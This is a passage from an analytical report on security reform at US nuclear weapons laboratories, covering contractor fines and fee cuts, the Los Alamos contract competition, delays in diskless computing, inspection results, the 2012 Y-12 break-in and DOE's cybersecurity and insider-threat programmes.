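The fines fall on contractors, not their employees, who can face criminal prosecution for knowingly passing on Restricted Data. Congress also capped the total annual fines for each of seven nonprofit operators, including the University of California, at that year's fee. The university was entirely exempt from fines for safety violations. After Los Alamos workers received radiation doses in several cases, NNSA calculated that without the exemption it would have fined the university $1.1 million, a record for the safety programme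 at the time.

The Energy Secretary can also issue a compliance order, which requires a contractor to correct a danger to secrets even if the contractor has broken no rule. A contractor that disobeys the order can be fined.

### The fee cut of January 2005

The NNSA punished the university for the problems behind the 2004 shutdown by paying it only $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million. The Spokesman-Review reported that the university had earned $6.8 million the year before. An "unsatisfactory" rating for operations cost it $2.1 million, and the NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, took away just over $3 million more. The university presumably lost the other $0.7 million or so because its scientific and other mission work was rated "good" rather than "outstanding".

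NNSA (2005) called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory. Brooks said the weak controls revealed by the search for the two nonexistent disks were "absolutely unacceptable". He was even more concerned about safety, so only part of the cut was a penalty for poor security.

The NNSA refused to reimburse about $14 million in shutdown costs, more than twice the fee cut. Salaries for the first two days accounted for $8 million, and subcontractor claims and other extra costs for $6.3 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). The NNSA refused on accounting grounds, because it considered the salaries ineligible and the other costs poorly explained.

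### Putting Los Alamos up for competition

Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced on 30 April 2003, more than a year before the shutdown, that he would open the Los Alamos contract to other bidders. He cited "systemic management failures" that had come to light in 2002. Los Alamos had fired two internal investigators after they publicly alleged widespread fraud, according to Physics Today's *LANL Contract to Open for Bid* (2003). In the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003), Abraham praised the laboratory's science and said its business services had to be as good.

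Earlier security scandals had still weakened the university's position. After the Wen Ho Lee case, DOE had added Appendix O to the contract to try to improve the university's performance. A statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2003) said this had failed and called the university "too obstinate, arrogant, and entrenched" to change. According to GAO, security was a key consideration by the time the NNSA held the competition in 2005.

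Abraham let the university finish its contract, because ending it early would have disrupted the laboratory's work and damaged morale. He also required any new contractor to keep the existing workforce, and promised to protect its pensions. This was sensible, since few people elsewhere knew how to design a nuclear weapon, but it meant that competition could replace the senior managers while leaving almost everyone who handled secrets in place. Closing the laboratory was not a believable threat either. When Representative Bart Stupak suggested it in May 2005, the laboratory's supporters quickly dismissed the idea as impractical and far too expensive.

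The University of California and the engineering company Bechtel bid together against Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. In December 2005 DOE chose the California team "despite repeated security and safety lapses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. The winning consortium, Los Alamos National Security, also included BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. Its contract ran for seven years, and good performance could earn it up to 13 more, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Feds pick Bechtel/California team to run Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

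APS News (2006) reported that the maximum annual fee rose about ninefold, to $79 million. A larger fee gave the government more to withhold, and companies that answer to shareholders had more reason than a university to care about losing it. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman called the arrangement "a new contract, with a new team". Other contractors could have drawn a different lesson, because the university still had a share in running the laboratory, through a venture that could earn far more than the old fee.

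### The fines after the 2006 USB case

The consortium took over on 1 June 2006, and the USB breach came to light that October. In July 2007 DOE proposed fining the university $3 million and the consortium $300,000. The university objected that it had not been managing the laboratory at the time. Investigators replied that the university had set up the weak controls and that the new managers had done nothing to correct them, according to Diverse: Issues in Higher Education.

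NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) confirmed the $3 million penalty that September. In December the university settled for $2.8 million, accepted responsibility and dropped its plan to challenge the penalty in court, according to NNSA (2007). It said it would pay out of its revenue from the laboratory contract, the Daily Nexus reported. The fine therefore reduced the university's earnings from Los Alamos but not its teaching budget. The consortium paid its $300,000 penalty.

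### The compliance order

On 12 July 2007 Bodman also issued a compliance order to the consortium, with penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day. A single violation left uncorrected for a year could have cost $36.5 million, far more than any security fine the Department of Energy had imposed on the laboratory. The department's *Compliance Orders* lists only one other, a 1999 safety order at the Hanford nuclear site.

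The Department of Energy's *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (2007) set out 14 actions. Among other things, the consortium had to:

- analyse, within 30 days, every information security fault reported at Los Alamos since 1999;
- submit a single plan for correcting the critical ones within 60 days;
- have its new high-security vault working by 28 September 2007;
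- obtain fresh security approval for all its classified computer systems by 12 December 2008;
- pay for outside assessments of whether the changes had been made and had worked.

DOE wanted the consortium to address the causes of security problems as well as the symptoms, including the laboratory's reliance on rules where it could have used engineered controls. But GAO found that most of the 27 actions in the consortium's plan were one-off tasks, such as recording that managers had met their staff to discuss security, putting reprimands in personnel files and revising the policy on escorting visitors. Once the consortium had finished the actions, in December 2008, DOE would no longer be able to use the daily fines. GAO concluded that the order could force the laboratory to correct problems but not to maintain the corrections.

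### What the security fee paid for

The annual fee had no such end date, so GAO thought it the most promising way to sustain improvements. Each year the NNSA wrote a plan that attached sums of money to particular results. Some measures were objective, such as meeting a deadline, and others depended on officials' judgment of how well the laboratory was run. GAO listed the objective security measures for two years:

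| Task | Fiscal 2007 | Fiscal 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the milestones in the yearly security plan | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| Keep accurate inventories of nuclear material | $670,000 | – |
| Get good ratings from government inspectors | $560,000 | $200,000 |
| Meet the milestones in the computer security plan | $270,000 | Assessed separately |
| Meet 90% of the milestones in a security construction project | – | $400,000 |
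| Write a plan to modernise security | – | $30,000 |
| Total | $2.7 million | $1.43 million |

In fiscal 2007 the consortium earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million, or 89%, although the USB breach had come to light in the first month of that year. The largest sum was for meeting milestones that the laboratory itself had set. In 2008 these included submitting a security plan, holding training sessions, publishing policies and maintaining equipment on schedule.

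A laboratory could earn its fee without becoming harder to steal from, because managers earned the money when they published a policy, whether or not anyone followed it. The consortium's own analysis found that the employee in the USB case had deliberately broken at least 11 security requirements, so another requirement was unlikely to have stopped her. Yet the fee gave managers a reason to do the paperwork first, because they knew exactly how much money it would earn. A senior NNSA security official told GAO that compliance with DOE's requirements did not ensure that a security programme worked.

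Of the $1.43 million, GAO classed only the last $30,000 as rewarding improvement across the laboratory, but that sum was for writing a document, and the NNSA had not told the laboratory what the document should contain. The $1.43 million was less than 3% of the $51.3 million the consortium could earn for performance in fiscal 2008.

GAO's criticism needs two qualifications. First, some of the measures did test results, since a laboratory cannot get a good inspection rating or keep an accurate plutonium inventory just by filing a plan on time. Second, the breach cost the consortium far more than the objective measures show. After the breach, the NNSA raised the part of the fee that depended on officials' judgment to just over $10 million, then paid only 35% of it. GAO attributed the low rating directly to the breach. The consortium lost about $6.6 million, more than twice what the university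 paid in its settlement and 22 times the consortium's own fine.

That was a serious penalty, but the consortium could not have predicted it from the plan. For fiscal 2008, only one of the 20 criteria for the judgment-based fee was specifically about security, and the NNSA had not decided how much weight to give it. Managers could therefore only guess how much a loss of secrets would cost the consortium, although they knew the cost of missing a deadline. GAO recommended a long-term security plan for the laboratory, with meaningful financial incentives for carrying it out. The NNSA did not respond directly to that recommendation, though it said the laboratory had made progress.

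### Contractors inspecting themselves

The government also relied on contractors to find their own security problems. In October 2007 the NNSA's Los Alamos office had 13 security staff, enough to cover 15% of the laboratory's facilities. The laboratory's self-assessments were supposed to cover much of the rest, but the office criticised them in fiscal 2003, 2005, 2006 and 2007. For 2007 the NNSA offered the consortium nearly $600,000 to improve them. The consortium missed the target, though the NNSA saw significant improvement.

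The consortium was also building a Contractor Assurance System, a set of measurements meant to give managers early warning of problems. By 2008 it tracked broad results, such as whether the laboratory delivered products on time, but not yet the everyday work processes where security problems would first appear. An NNSA official told GAO that completing the system might take another three or four years, which would be five or six years after the consortium took over. The laboratory's own review in September 2007 found that some divisions were not using the system and that many managers did not yet see the point of it.

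Self-assessment could miss relevant facts, as a case from December 2012 shows. Laboratory employees in Nevada discovered that a secret item containing nuclear material had never been sent from Los Alamos, although records showed it as shipped in 2007. Nobody could find it. After an inquiry, the consortium judged that the risk of a compromise was low, partly because it believed guards had searched everyone leaving the building until August 2007, but the searches had stopped in April 2006, according to NNSA (2015).

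The consortium had rated the control of classified material as high risk and promised a "full-scope" self-assessment for fiscal 2012, but it left out everything stored openly in vaults and vault-type rooms. When the NNSA objected, the consortium replied that the agency had approved its plan. The NNSA rejected this defence because the plan had promised a full review. It fined the consortium $192,500, down from a proposed $247,500.

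Sandia's contractor had similar trouble. Thirteen slides in an employee's presentation contained classified information, some of it about weapon design. Bradley and Tabirian (2015) reported in *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* that the violations dated back to 1997, but the laboratory did not discover them until 2012. The $577,500 penalty covered six violations, and NNSA (2015) again listed self-assessment among the contractor's failings.

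### Why the consortium lost Los Alamos

The consortium could have kept the contract for 20 years but lost it after about 12. In 2018 the NNSA replaced the consortium with Triad National Security, formed by the research organisation Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and, once again, the University of California.

The public evidence suggests that safety failures led to much heavier penalties than security failures did. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste packed at Los Alamos was involved in a radiation release at an underground waste store. DOE paid the consortium $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million for that year and shortened its contract by a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The lost fee was about 300 times the fine for the missing secret item. DOE's *Notices of Violation*, which covers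 2015 to 2020, lists six notices to the consortium, five about safety and one about classified material.

The gap exists partly because the contamination at the waste store was visible, while nobody could establish whether the missing item had reached a foreign government or been destroyed without a record. A penalty based on proven damage will usually be smaller for a lost secret, even if the loss could be more serious.

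In July 2026, when Triad still ran Los Alamos, DOE sent it an enforcement letter about weaknesses in how it classified nuclear facilities by hazard (Department of Energy, *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC*, 2026). DOE has also used these letters, which carry no fine, for security problems. It sent Triad one in October 2024 because people kept taking unauthorised devices into secure areas (Department of Energy, *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC*, 2024). In August 2025 it wrote to Livermore's contractor about the same problem, which had recurred there over three years and involved devices including mobile phones (Department of Energy, 2025).

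## How long did the changes take, and what set the pace?

DOE could halt work at its laboratories within weeks of a scandal, but it needed more than four years to replace the computers that let people copy secrets. A new agency took months to set up, and most changes that required new equipment or detailed rules took years. Money and technology explain part of the delay. Much of the rest was time spent waiting for someone in charge to adopt a plan, or for the laboratories to make changes that officials had already announced.

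| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos reports two disks missing, 7 July 2004 | DOE-wide halt to work with classified removable media, 26 July 2004 | 19 days |
| Los Alamos dismisses Wen Ho Lee, 8 March 1999 | DOE shuts down classified computers, 6 April 1999 | 29 days |
| Rudman report, mid-June 1999 | NNSA starts work, 1 March 2000 | Under 9 months |
| Clinton signs PDD-61, 11 February 1998 | DOE sends its plan to the laboratories, 4 March 1999 | 386 days |
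| CIA receives the walk-in document, 1995 | Clinton signs PDD-61, 11 February 1998 | 2 to 3 years |
| Scientists' report on the polygraph, October 2002 | DOE ends routine screening, 30 October 2006 | About 4 years |
| Abraham announces diskless computing, 7 May 2004 | Conversion deadline, 30 September 2008 | About 4 years 5 months |
| Congress allows security fines, October 1999 | DOE's rule takes effect, 25 February 2005 | About 5 years 5 months |
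| First department-wide diskless plan, August 2000 | Conversion deadline, 30 September 2008 | About 8 years |

Nearly half of the eight years in the last row passed before an Energy Secretary publicly adopted the idea. The two intervals for diskless computing are measured to a deadline, so some offices may have finished later.

### Thirty-five months to order a lock

Some very small jobs took longer than the president's order. Each year DOE's security officials audited the weapons laboratories and plants, and the next year they reported whether the sites had fixed the faults. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board published nine delays from these audits:

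| Months | What took so long |
|---|---|
| 11 | Noticing that a dead employee still had four classified documents assigned to him |
| 20 | Making sure that badly stored classified computer media were safe |
| 24 | Ordering security labels for mislabelled software |
| 31 | Dealing with 2,750 unclassified terminals, out of 3,000, that people were using on a classified network |
| 31 | Writing and approving a network security plan |
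| 35 | Writing a work order to replace a lock at a building with sensitive nuclear information |
| 45 | Repairing a doorknob that stuck open and gave access to sensitive areas |
| 51 | Securing cryptographic material for secure telephones |
| Unknown | Discovering that someone had forced the door of a laboratory's main telephone equipment room and destroyed the lock |

The panel presumably picked these cases because they were embarrassing, and it did not report how many faults the sites fixed promptly, so its list is not evidence of how long a typical repair took. The cases do show that DOE's annual follow-up could fail completely, since a fault that lasted 51 months should have come up in about four yearly reports. Several agencies fought over PDD-61, yet it reached the laboratories in little more than a third of the time DOE took to write the work order for the lock.

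### What caused the delays

Lack of legal authority was seldom the main obstacle. DOE already had the power to ban unauthorised copying and to have a door mended, but it did not always use its powers, as with the fines. Creating the NNSA did require a new law, which Congress passed within four months of the Rudman report. Background investigations were a partial exception. In *Security Police Officer Training Competition*, a speech to DOE's guards, Abraham (2004) said Congress had allowed the government's central personnel office to do some of them, which he expected to shorten the wait for clearances greatly.

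Money mattered more, especially for diskless computing. In July 2004 Danielle Brian, who ran the Project on Government Oversight, complained in *POGO Letter to DOE Deputy Secretary McSlarrow, Chairman Barton and Representative DeGette* that officials now put the cost at $30 million to $40 million for Los Alamos alone, when in 2000 they had expected to convert every site for $10 million to $15 million. She thought the NNSA's sites exaggerated the cost of things they did not want to do. But Los Alamos later spent about $48 million just on extending its classified network, so the higher estimate was probably closer to the truth.

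Limited classified computing slowed the changes. In his review of NNSA security, Mies (2005) found the agency "resource poor" in classified networks and terminals. He also found that DOE and the NNSA had spent too little on computer security, particularly on protection against insiders.

The limits of diskless computing held back weapons designers more than office staff, so they were a good reason to convert the designers last but a weak reason to delay everyone else. A computer scientist demonstrated prototype diskless workstations at a CIA meeting in September 1987, according to the CIA's *ISB Meeting Minutes* (1987). An accompanying paper described several ways to stop people from saving files on floppy disks. A computer could keep its working files in memory that went blank when the power was off, store them on a central machine, or, in what the paper called a "neutered" PC, use a disk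 drive that could read but not write. The paper warned that people doing heavy analysis would lose much of their productivity without a local network. In 2004, Abraham was still asking DOE to improve high-speed diskless computing so that it could handle weapons design.

DOE was short of staff in several parts of its security system. In 1947 its predecessor had a backlog of more than 13,000 background investigations, and four decades later GAO found a backlog of more than 120,000. Mies reported that the NNSA had too few people to direct security policy in the field or help sites carry it out, and no effective way to verify its security guidance. Abraham said guards had worked so much overtime since September 2001 that local managers were deciding which training they could fit in.

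Turnover among the Energy Department's leaders made long projects risky. The Rudman panel found that Energy Secretaries stayed about two and a half years on average and under secretaries less than 18 months. By contrast, it noted, NASA's administrator had been in office for seven years and had turned his agency around. A five-year plan at the department would therefore normally need the support of at least two Secretaries. In 2004 Peter Stockton, the former DOE adviser, told Nextgov that many laboratory employees were counting on the possibility that Abraham would leave after the presidential election. Abraham did leave, but the diskless plan survived under his successor.

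Habit is the best explanation for how long it took to change the locks, labels and doorknobs, since those changes needed little money and no new technology. Habit also affected larger reforms, such as a plan in 2000 to move to diskless computers, which the NNSA reportedly shelved to protect morale.

### Reforms that were quick on paper

Computer controls had the longest gap between announcement and effect. Richardson promised controls on portable storage in May 1999. In October 2001, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group campaigning for diskless computing, reported in *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos?* that it was still "virtually as easy" for an insider to walk out with weapons data on a tape or disk as it had been at the time of the Lee case. The group had a position to promote, but later events supported its claim. In October 2006, more than seven years after Richardson's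 promise, police in the drug case found 408 classified documents on three memory sticks and another 456 pages on paper. The NNSA started filling USB ports with glue only after that, according to the group's *Letter from POGO to DOE Secretary Bodman regarding unnecessary ongoing cybersecurity weaknesses*.

The NNSA also existed in law well before it worked as intended. The Senate confirmed its first permanent head, General John Gordon, in June 2000, more than three months after the agency opened, Democracy Now! reported. The agency did not abolish the large field offices until December 2002, and its dispute with DOE over counterintelligence lasted until Congress intervened in 2006.

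Earlier attempts to control foreign visitors had followed the same pattern. By September 1992 DOE had databases for tracking visitors, but the laboratories often did not enter the information and each wrote its own program instead. The databases were not linked, so a counterintelligence officer could not easily check whether a visitor had been to another laboratory. In 1996 a DOE task force asked the intelligence office for a better way to define sensitive subjects but set no deadline. The Rudman panel found no evidence that the office had done the work, and DOE did not send the laboratories a list of sensitive subjects until July 1999.

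### The physical build-up of the 1980s

DOE had carried out one large security programme before the espionage scandals, the five-year build-up that followed the 1983 report on terrorism. Spending on upgrades nearly tripled. President Reagan signed a directive on DOE security and had the department form a steering group to oversee the physical improvements. DOE opened a training academy for guards in 1984.

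The programme had advantages over the computer reforms because DOE could buy fences, alarms and guard towers without changing how a physicist worked, and officials could see whether a contractor had built them. In June 1985 DOE told the president that it had made progress on construction but that protection problems remained at a number of facilities, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Security and CI Chronology*. Inspectors were still finding weaknesses in the early 1990s, when DOE was spending nearly $1 billion a year to protect its weapons facilities, according to GAO (1991).

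The build-up also focused on outsiders, although DOE was already telling the president that the threat from insiders was serious. In 1988 a DOE official said the department had done "essentially all that can be done against the outsider threat". DOE had also introduced a programme to check the reliability of people in sensitive jobs and tightened its rules on classified documents. Three years later, however, Livermore could not account for about 10,000 classified documents.

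The Defense Department was slow too. In autumn 1979, GAO found that many of the security problems it had seen a year earlier remained at five of the department's nuclear weapon sites. The department had first recognised serious weaknesses seven years before, and issued its upgrading requirements four and a half years before. According to *Assessment of Various Aspects of This Nation's Nuclear Safeguards Programs*, all five sites met most of the minimum standards, but each still needed important improvements. DOE's weak management and scientific culture cannot fully explain slow reform, because a military department that did not run these laboratories had similar delays.

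### The intelligence agencies after Aldrich Ames

Critics of DOE's five-year diskless plan pointed to the intelligence agencies, which had removed portable media from their classified networks after the Ames case. Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for nearly nine years before the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. In his last job he copied classified documents onto disks and took them home. In November 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended that the CIA make such copying impossible. The CIA's computer staff had demonstrated a way to prevent it more than seven years earlier. The committee also wanted the CIA to resume random searches of people leaving its buildings. The agency had introduced these searches in the late 1970s and soon dropped them because they were inconvenient.

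The CIA replied with a ten-page list of measures that it said already reflected most of the committee's recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994). The committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, answered, "We have not seen these changes."

The next spy case suggests that he had a point. In 1996 agents searched a van belonging to Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, and found a laptop and a diskette containing classified CIA documents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Thankless Task of Catching a Spy*. But audits of his computer use helped to catch him by showing that he had been retrieving material unrelated to his job. The Senate committee had asked for better audits of this kind. CIA Director John Deutch and FBI Director Louis Freeh said the post-Ames reforms had led to a faster arrest, since Nicholson had allegedly spied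 for only two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Difficult Divorce Stirs New Questions in CIA Spy Case* reported that some facts seemed to conflict with their account.

Deutch's own security habits were no better than the laboratories'. The CIA Office of Inspector General later found that throughout his time as director he had processed classified information on computers meant for unclassified work, including at his two homes.

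Nextgov placed the agencies' change in the 1990s but gave no start or finish date. If the agencies began soon after Ames's arrest, they could have taken nearly six years, longer than DOE's plan, so the comparison does not show that DOE could have moved much faster. The removal was also not complete everywhere. Edward Snowden, a system administrator, took documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. Afterward, a former official said the agency's ban on thumb drives had always had exceptions, particularly for network administrators, according to press reports quoted by emptywheel (2013).

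The military offers a better example of speed. By March 2011, while WikiLeaks was still publishing stolen government files, the Defense Department had disabled writing to removable media on most terminals of its classified network, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). This was quick because the department turned off a function on existing computers instead of replacing them. The computers still had internal storage, and a skilled administrator might have turned the function back on, but the change offered some protection while slower work continued. DOE could probably have done the same on many machines years before it resorted to glue.

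### Does reform need a scandal?

People who worked on laboratory security often assumed that only a scandal could speed up reform, and some evidence supports them. DOE introduced polygraph screening nine days after Los Alamos dismissed Lee. When two hard drives went missing in 2000, DOE's security chief, Eugene Habiger, admitted that he had not suggested changing how the laboratories tracked such items because "there was no human failure prior to May", according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000). The government had loosened its tracking rules in 1993, and nobody at Los Alamos recorded who had the drives, but Habiger ordered a checkout system only after they went missing.

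But several important reforms began without a public scandal. A report on possible attacks prompted the 1983 build-up. GAO's criticism in 1988 worried Watkins, who ordered his review the following year. Clinton signed PDD-61 more than a year before the public heard of Lee, although the FBI's private warnings had alarmed Clinton's advisers. Abraham announced the diskless plan two months before Los Alamos reported disks missing in 2004, but he mentioned earlier problems with classified disks and hard drives, so past scandals may have influenced him.

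The timing of reforms is also poor evidence that scandals cause them, because scandals were common. The Project On Government Oversight counted seven cases of missing or mishandled classified computer equipment and media at Los Alamos between 2002 and 2004, so almost any reform in those years would have come soon after one.

Officials drew up the diskless plan in August 2000, about two months after the missing hard drives reappeared behind a copying machine. According to the watchdog report quoted by Network Computing, they wanted to act "before the Hill or the press found out" how little protection DOE had against insiders. The NNSA shelved the plan despite the recent scandal.

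Public pressure worked best on decisions that a Secretary could make alone, such as halting work or ordering an inventory. It did less to speed the installation of cables, servers and vaults. After the July 2004 scandal, Abraham asked for a faster conversion, and officials expected Los Alamos to finish within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lapse Halts Work at Los Alamos*. The final deadline was only seven months earlier than his original five-year deadline. If Los Alamos had met the two-year forecast, it would have finished by July 2006, three months before police found the memory sticks.

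## Are the laboratories more secure today?

The weapons laboratories are probably better protected than in 1999 against an employee who tries to carry secrets out on a disk. Auditors still find weaknesses in DOE's computer networks and in its programme for spotting disloyal insiders. People outside government cannot tell whether foreign spies are getting less secret information than in the 1990s, and the government may not know either.

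### What would count as evidence?

| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Better detection raises the number, and fear of punishment lowers it |
| Inspection ratings | Standards change, and sites can prepare for a visit |
| Known espionage cases | The most successful spies never become known cases |
| Mock attacks | They test guards and alarms, but not whether an employee can copy files |

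Laboratory officials admitted at a House committee hearing in 2008 that there was probably hostile activity on their networks that they did not know about, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *GAO says security threatened at national nuclear labs*. It was the committee's fourteenth hearing on laboratory security in eight years.

### 57 incidents at Los Alamos

In January 2008 GAO reported that 57 security incidents at Los Alamos between October 2002 and June 2007 had compromised or may have compromised classified information, an average of one a month. Thirty-seven involved weapons data, which put them in DOE's most serious class. Nine involved information classified as secret, and 11 involved confidential information, the lowest level of classification.

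These classes depended on the type of information at risk, whether or not anyone had obtained it. The most serious incidents included the USB case of October 2006, in which a contract worker took hundreds of pages home, and a case from November 2003, in which the laboratory could not account for nine disks and similar items during a move. DOE concluded that staff had probably destroyed those items earlier. Each case counts as one incident, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how much information left the laboratory.

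Laboratory officials said that incidents had declined between fiscal 2006 and June 2007, but GAO replied that the period was too short to establish a trend. That September, the laboratory's director, Michael Anastasio, told Congress that unauthorised disclosures had fallen by about half in 24 months (*Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio*, 2008).

He gave no numbers for this claim, and he was also president of the company whose fee depended partly on security. But the laboratory had increased its random searches from about 10 a day to more than 200, which should have made some incidents easier to detect. That makes a fall in reported disclosures mildly encouraging.

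According to Anastasio, the laboratory made most of its large cut in accountable disks under the University of California, before the new contractor took over in June 2006. Only about 12,000 of the original 87,000 items were left by then, he said. Laboratory officials, however, told GAO that the cut had been made since the takeover.

The laboratory reported no loss or theft of nuclear material in the same period, but its records were too weak to make this fully reassuring. Staff had not fully inventoried one vault, which held more than 11,000 containers, for over a decade. In another case, they created a new container of nuclear material without recording it on time. DOE's inspector general warned that someone could have diverted the material without leaving a record that it had existed.

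### Inspection ratings

Inspectors' ratings of the NNSA's sites fell sharply in the early 2000s, partly because the government raised its standards after the September 2001 attacks. In 2008, inspection results for Livermore and Los Alamos differed widely.

*Nuclear Security*, testimony to Congress by three GAO officials (Aloise, Barkakati and Wilshusen, 2008), describes poor security at Livermore. In April 2008, DOE's independent inspectors evaluated the laboratory in an exercise that included a mock terrorist attack on a sensitive building. They gave it the lowest possible ratings for its guards' performance and its physical protection of classified items. Only six months earlier, the NNSA's site office had rated Livermore's security 100% satisfactory.

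Livermore's performance had also changed over time, and its record shows that a good rating can quickly go out of date. Inspectors found serious weaknesses in 1999, and the laboratory had corrected most of them by 2002. Its guards still performed well in an exercise in December 2006. Over the next 16 months, however, the laboratory did not fully test its guards or try out some of the equipment they relied on.

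Los Alamos did much better in an inspection in August and September 2008. According to Anastasio, the draft report gave it the top rating in five of seven areas, including guards, alarms and the management of security. The report found that the laboratory needed improvement in the other two, which were accounting for nuclear material and protecting classified documents and other items, the area where most of its scandals had occurred.

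Federal inspectors also differed over Los Alamos. In fiscal 2003, 2007 and 2008, DOE's independent inspectors criticised how the laboratory stored classified weapon parts outside approved containers and vaults. GAO found that the NNSA's site office, which approved these arrangements, never raised the problem itself. The independent inspectors' ratings therefore deserve more weight than the site offices', although the independent inspectors came less often.

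Livermore's contractor later announced that a new inspection had confirmed that security had improved since April 2008. Lobsenz described the announcement as a striking departure from DOE's usual secrecy about such reviews. That secrecy can keep useful information from an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from tracking the ratings to the present.

### The break-in at Y-12

The clearest public test of the NNSA's physical security was a break-in at Y-12, a weapons plant the agency also oversees. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through three fences around the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outer wall and beat on it with a hammer, but did not get inside.

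Y-12 was planning to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that the alarms had worked but people had responded badly:

- A camera covering the place where the activists entered had been broken for about six months.
- Another camera showed the activists, but the officer operating it did not notice them.
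- An officer inside the building silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering assumed that it came from maintenance workers.
- The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

False alarms were common at Y-12, and guards took about 20 minutes to arrive, according to the Project On Government Oversight's article *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*.

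Federal officials at the site knew about the backlog of broken equipment but told the inspector general that they could not make the contractor fix it because the NNSA had introduced its Contractor Assurance System, under which contractors monitored their own performance. The officials believed they had no power to intervene as long as the contractor had identified the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. In 2008, Los Alamos had named the same kind of system as one of its main ways to make security improvements last.

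The system also left headquarters misinformed. Site officials based their quarterly reports on the contractor's self-assessments, and the NNSA based its own high ratings on those reports. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, DOE's independent inspectors had found a high probability that Y-12 would detect intruders. That finding was accurate, since the alarms did go off, but the inspectors had examined only the alarm system and had not assessed how well the guards would respond.

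On 29 August, during the inspection that followed the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the guards' written test in a patrol vehicle, a day before they were due to take it. The security contractor had distributed the test and its answers to many employees, including officers of the rank it was meant to test, so the inspectors had to rewrite it. Investigators found no evidence that the contractor had meant to cheat, but they doubted the testimony of some of the people involved, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

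### Weaknesses in the networks

Los Alamos had removed most of its disks by 2008, but its computer networks still had problems. A GAO audit in 2009 found significant weaknesses in the classified network. Aloise and his colleagues had described others in the unclassified network, which held some sensitive nuclear information and export-controlled data. After logging in securely, a user could create a simple password that gave access to some of that information. In May 2008 the unclassified network had 688 foreign users, about 300 of them from sensitive countries.

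GAO's later review, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), assessed the whole NNSA against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for computer security and keeping a plan for monitoring threats continuously. The NNSA had fully adopted four of the practices for ordinary computer systems, including those used to design weapons, and its contractors had fully adopted three. The agency had not fully adopted any of them for factory equipment and building controls. Three of its seven site contractors did not think their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' computer security.

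The NNSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed them as implemented, a better record than DOE had in the 1990s. But GAO closed most of them because the NNSA had issued new directives, plans or guidance, which is weaker evidence of security than a test showing that intruders could not get in. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (June 2023) reported that the NNSA was still trying to list the computer systems built into its weapons and manufacturing equipment.

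Two years later, in July 2025, hackers breached the NNSA's network through a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document management software. The attack began to affect DOE on 18 July, and a department spokesman confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (2025) reports Microsoft's statement that three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint flaws since as early as 7 July. But Microsoft was still investigating whether others had used the flaws too, so its statement did not establish who had breached the NNSA's network.

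*Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports, citing an unnamed source, that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been lost in the breach. DOE said the effect on the department was minimal. If both accounts are right, the intrusion is some evidence that separating classified networks from the internet works. But the source spoke only five days after the attack reached DOE, and investigators may not have finished checking what the hackers had seen.

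More recent audits suggest that DOE is still slow to fix known faults. For fiscal 2025, the DOE Office of Inspector General issued 33 findings about computer security, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years. These covered unclassified systems throughout the department, so they cannot show how the weapons laboratories performed. According to MeriTalk, the inspector general also warned in December 2025 that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and computer security. In May 2026, the inspector general's office finished an audit of how DOE governs computer security, *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), but withheld the full report and published only highlights.

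### Watching trusted employees

DOE set up an Insider Threat Program in 2014 to identify employees, contractors and trusted visitors who might steal secrets or cause other harm. More than eight years later it had still not put all the required measures in place, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). HSToday reported that seven measures were missing, although independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. DOE did not formally track its responses to those reviews or ensure that employees were trained to recognise and report a possible threat.

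Responsibility for the programme was again divided between two DOE offices. Its senior official worked in the security office, but the counterintelligence office controlled the analysis of incidents and the response to them, and the two offices reported separately to the Energy Secretary. Defense One (2023) reported that DOE's budget had no dedicated money for the contractor-run weapons sites to carry out their part of the programme. DOE changed the programme's leadership in February 2023, shortly before GAO published its review.

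GAO did not find that a spy had exploited these gaps. But Wen Ho Lee copied files for years without anyone noticing, and this kind of programme should catch such behaviour early. DOE has done more to make copying difficult than to detect employees preparing to do it.

### Did China gain more by hiring than by stealing?

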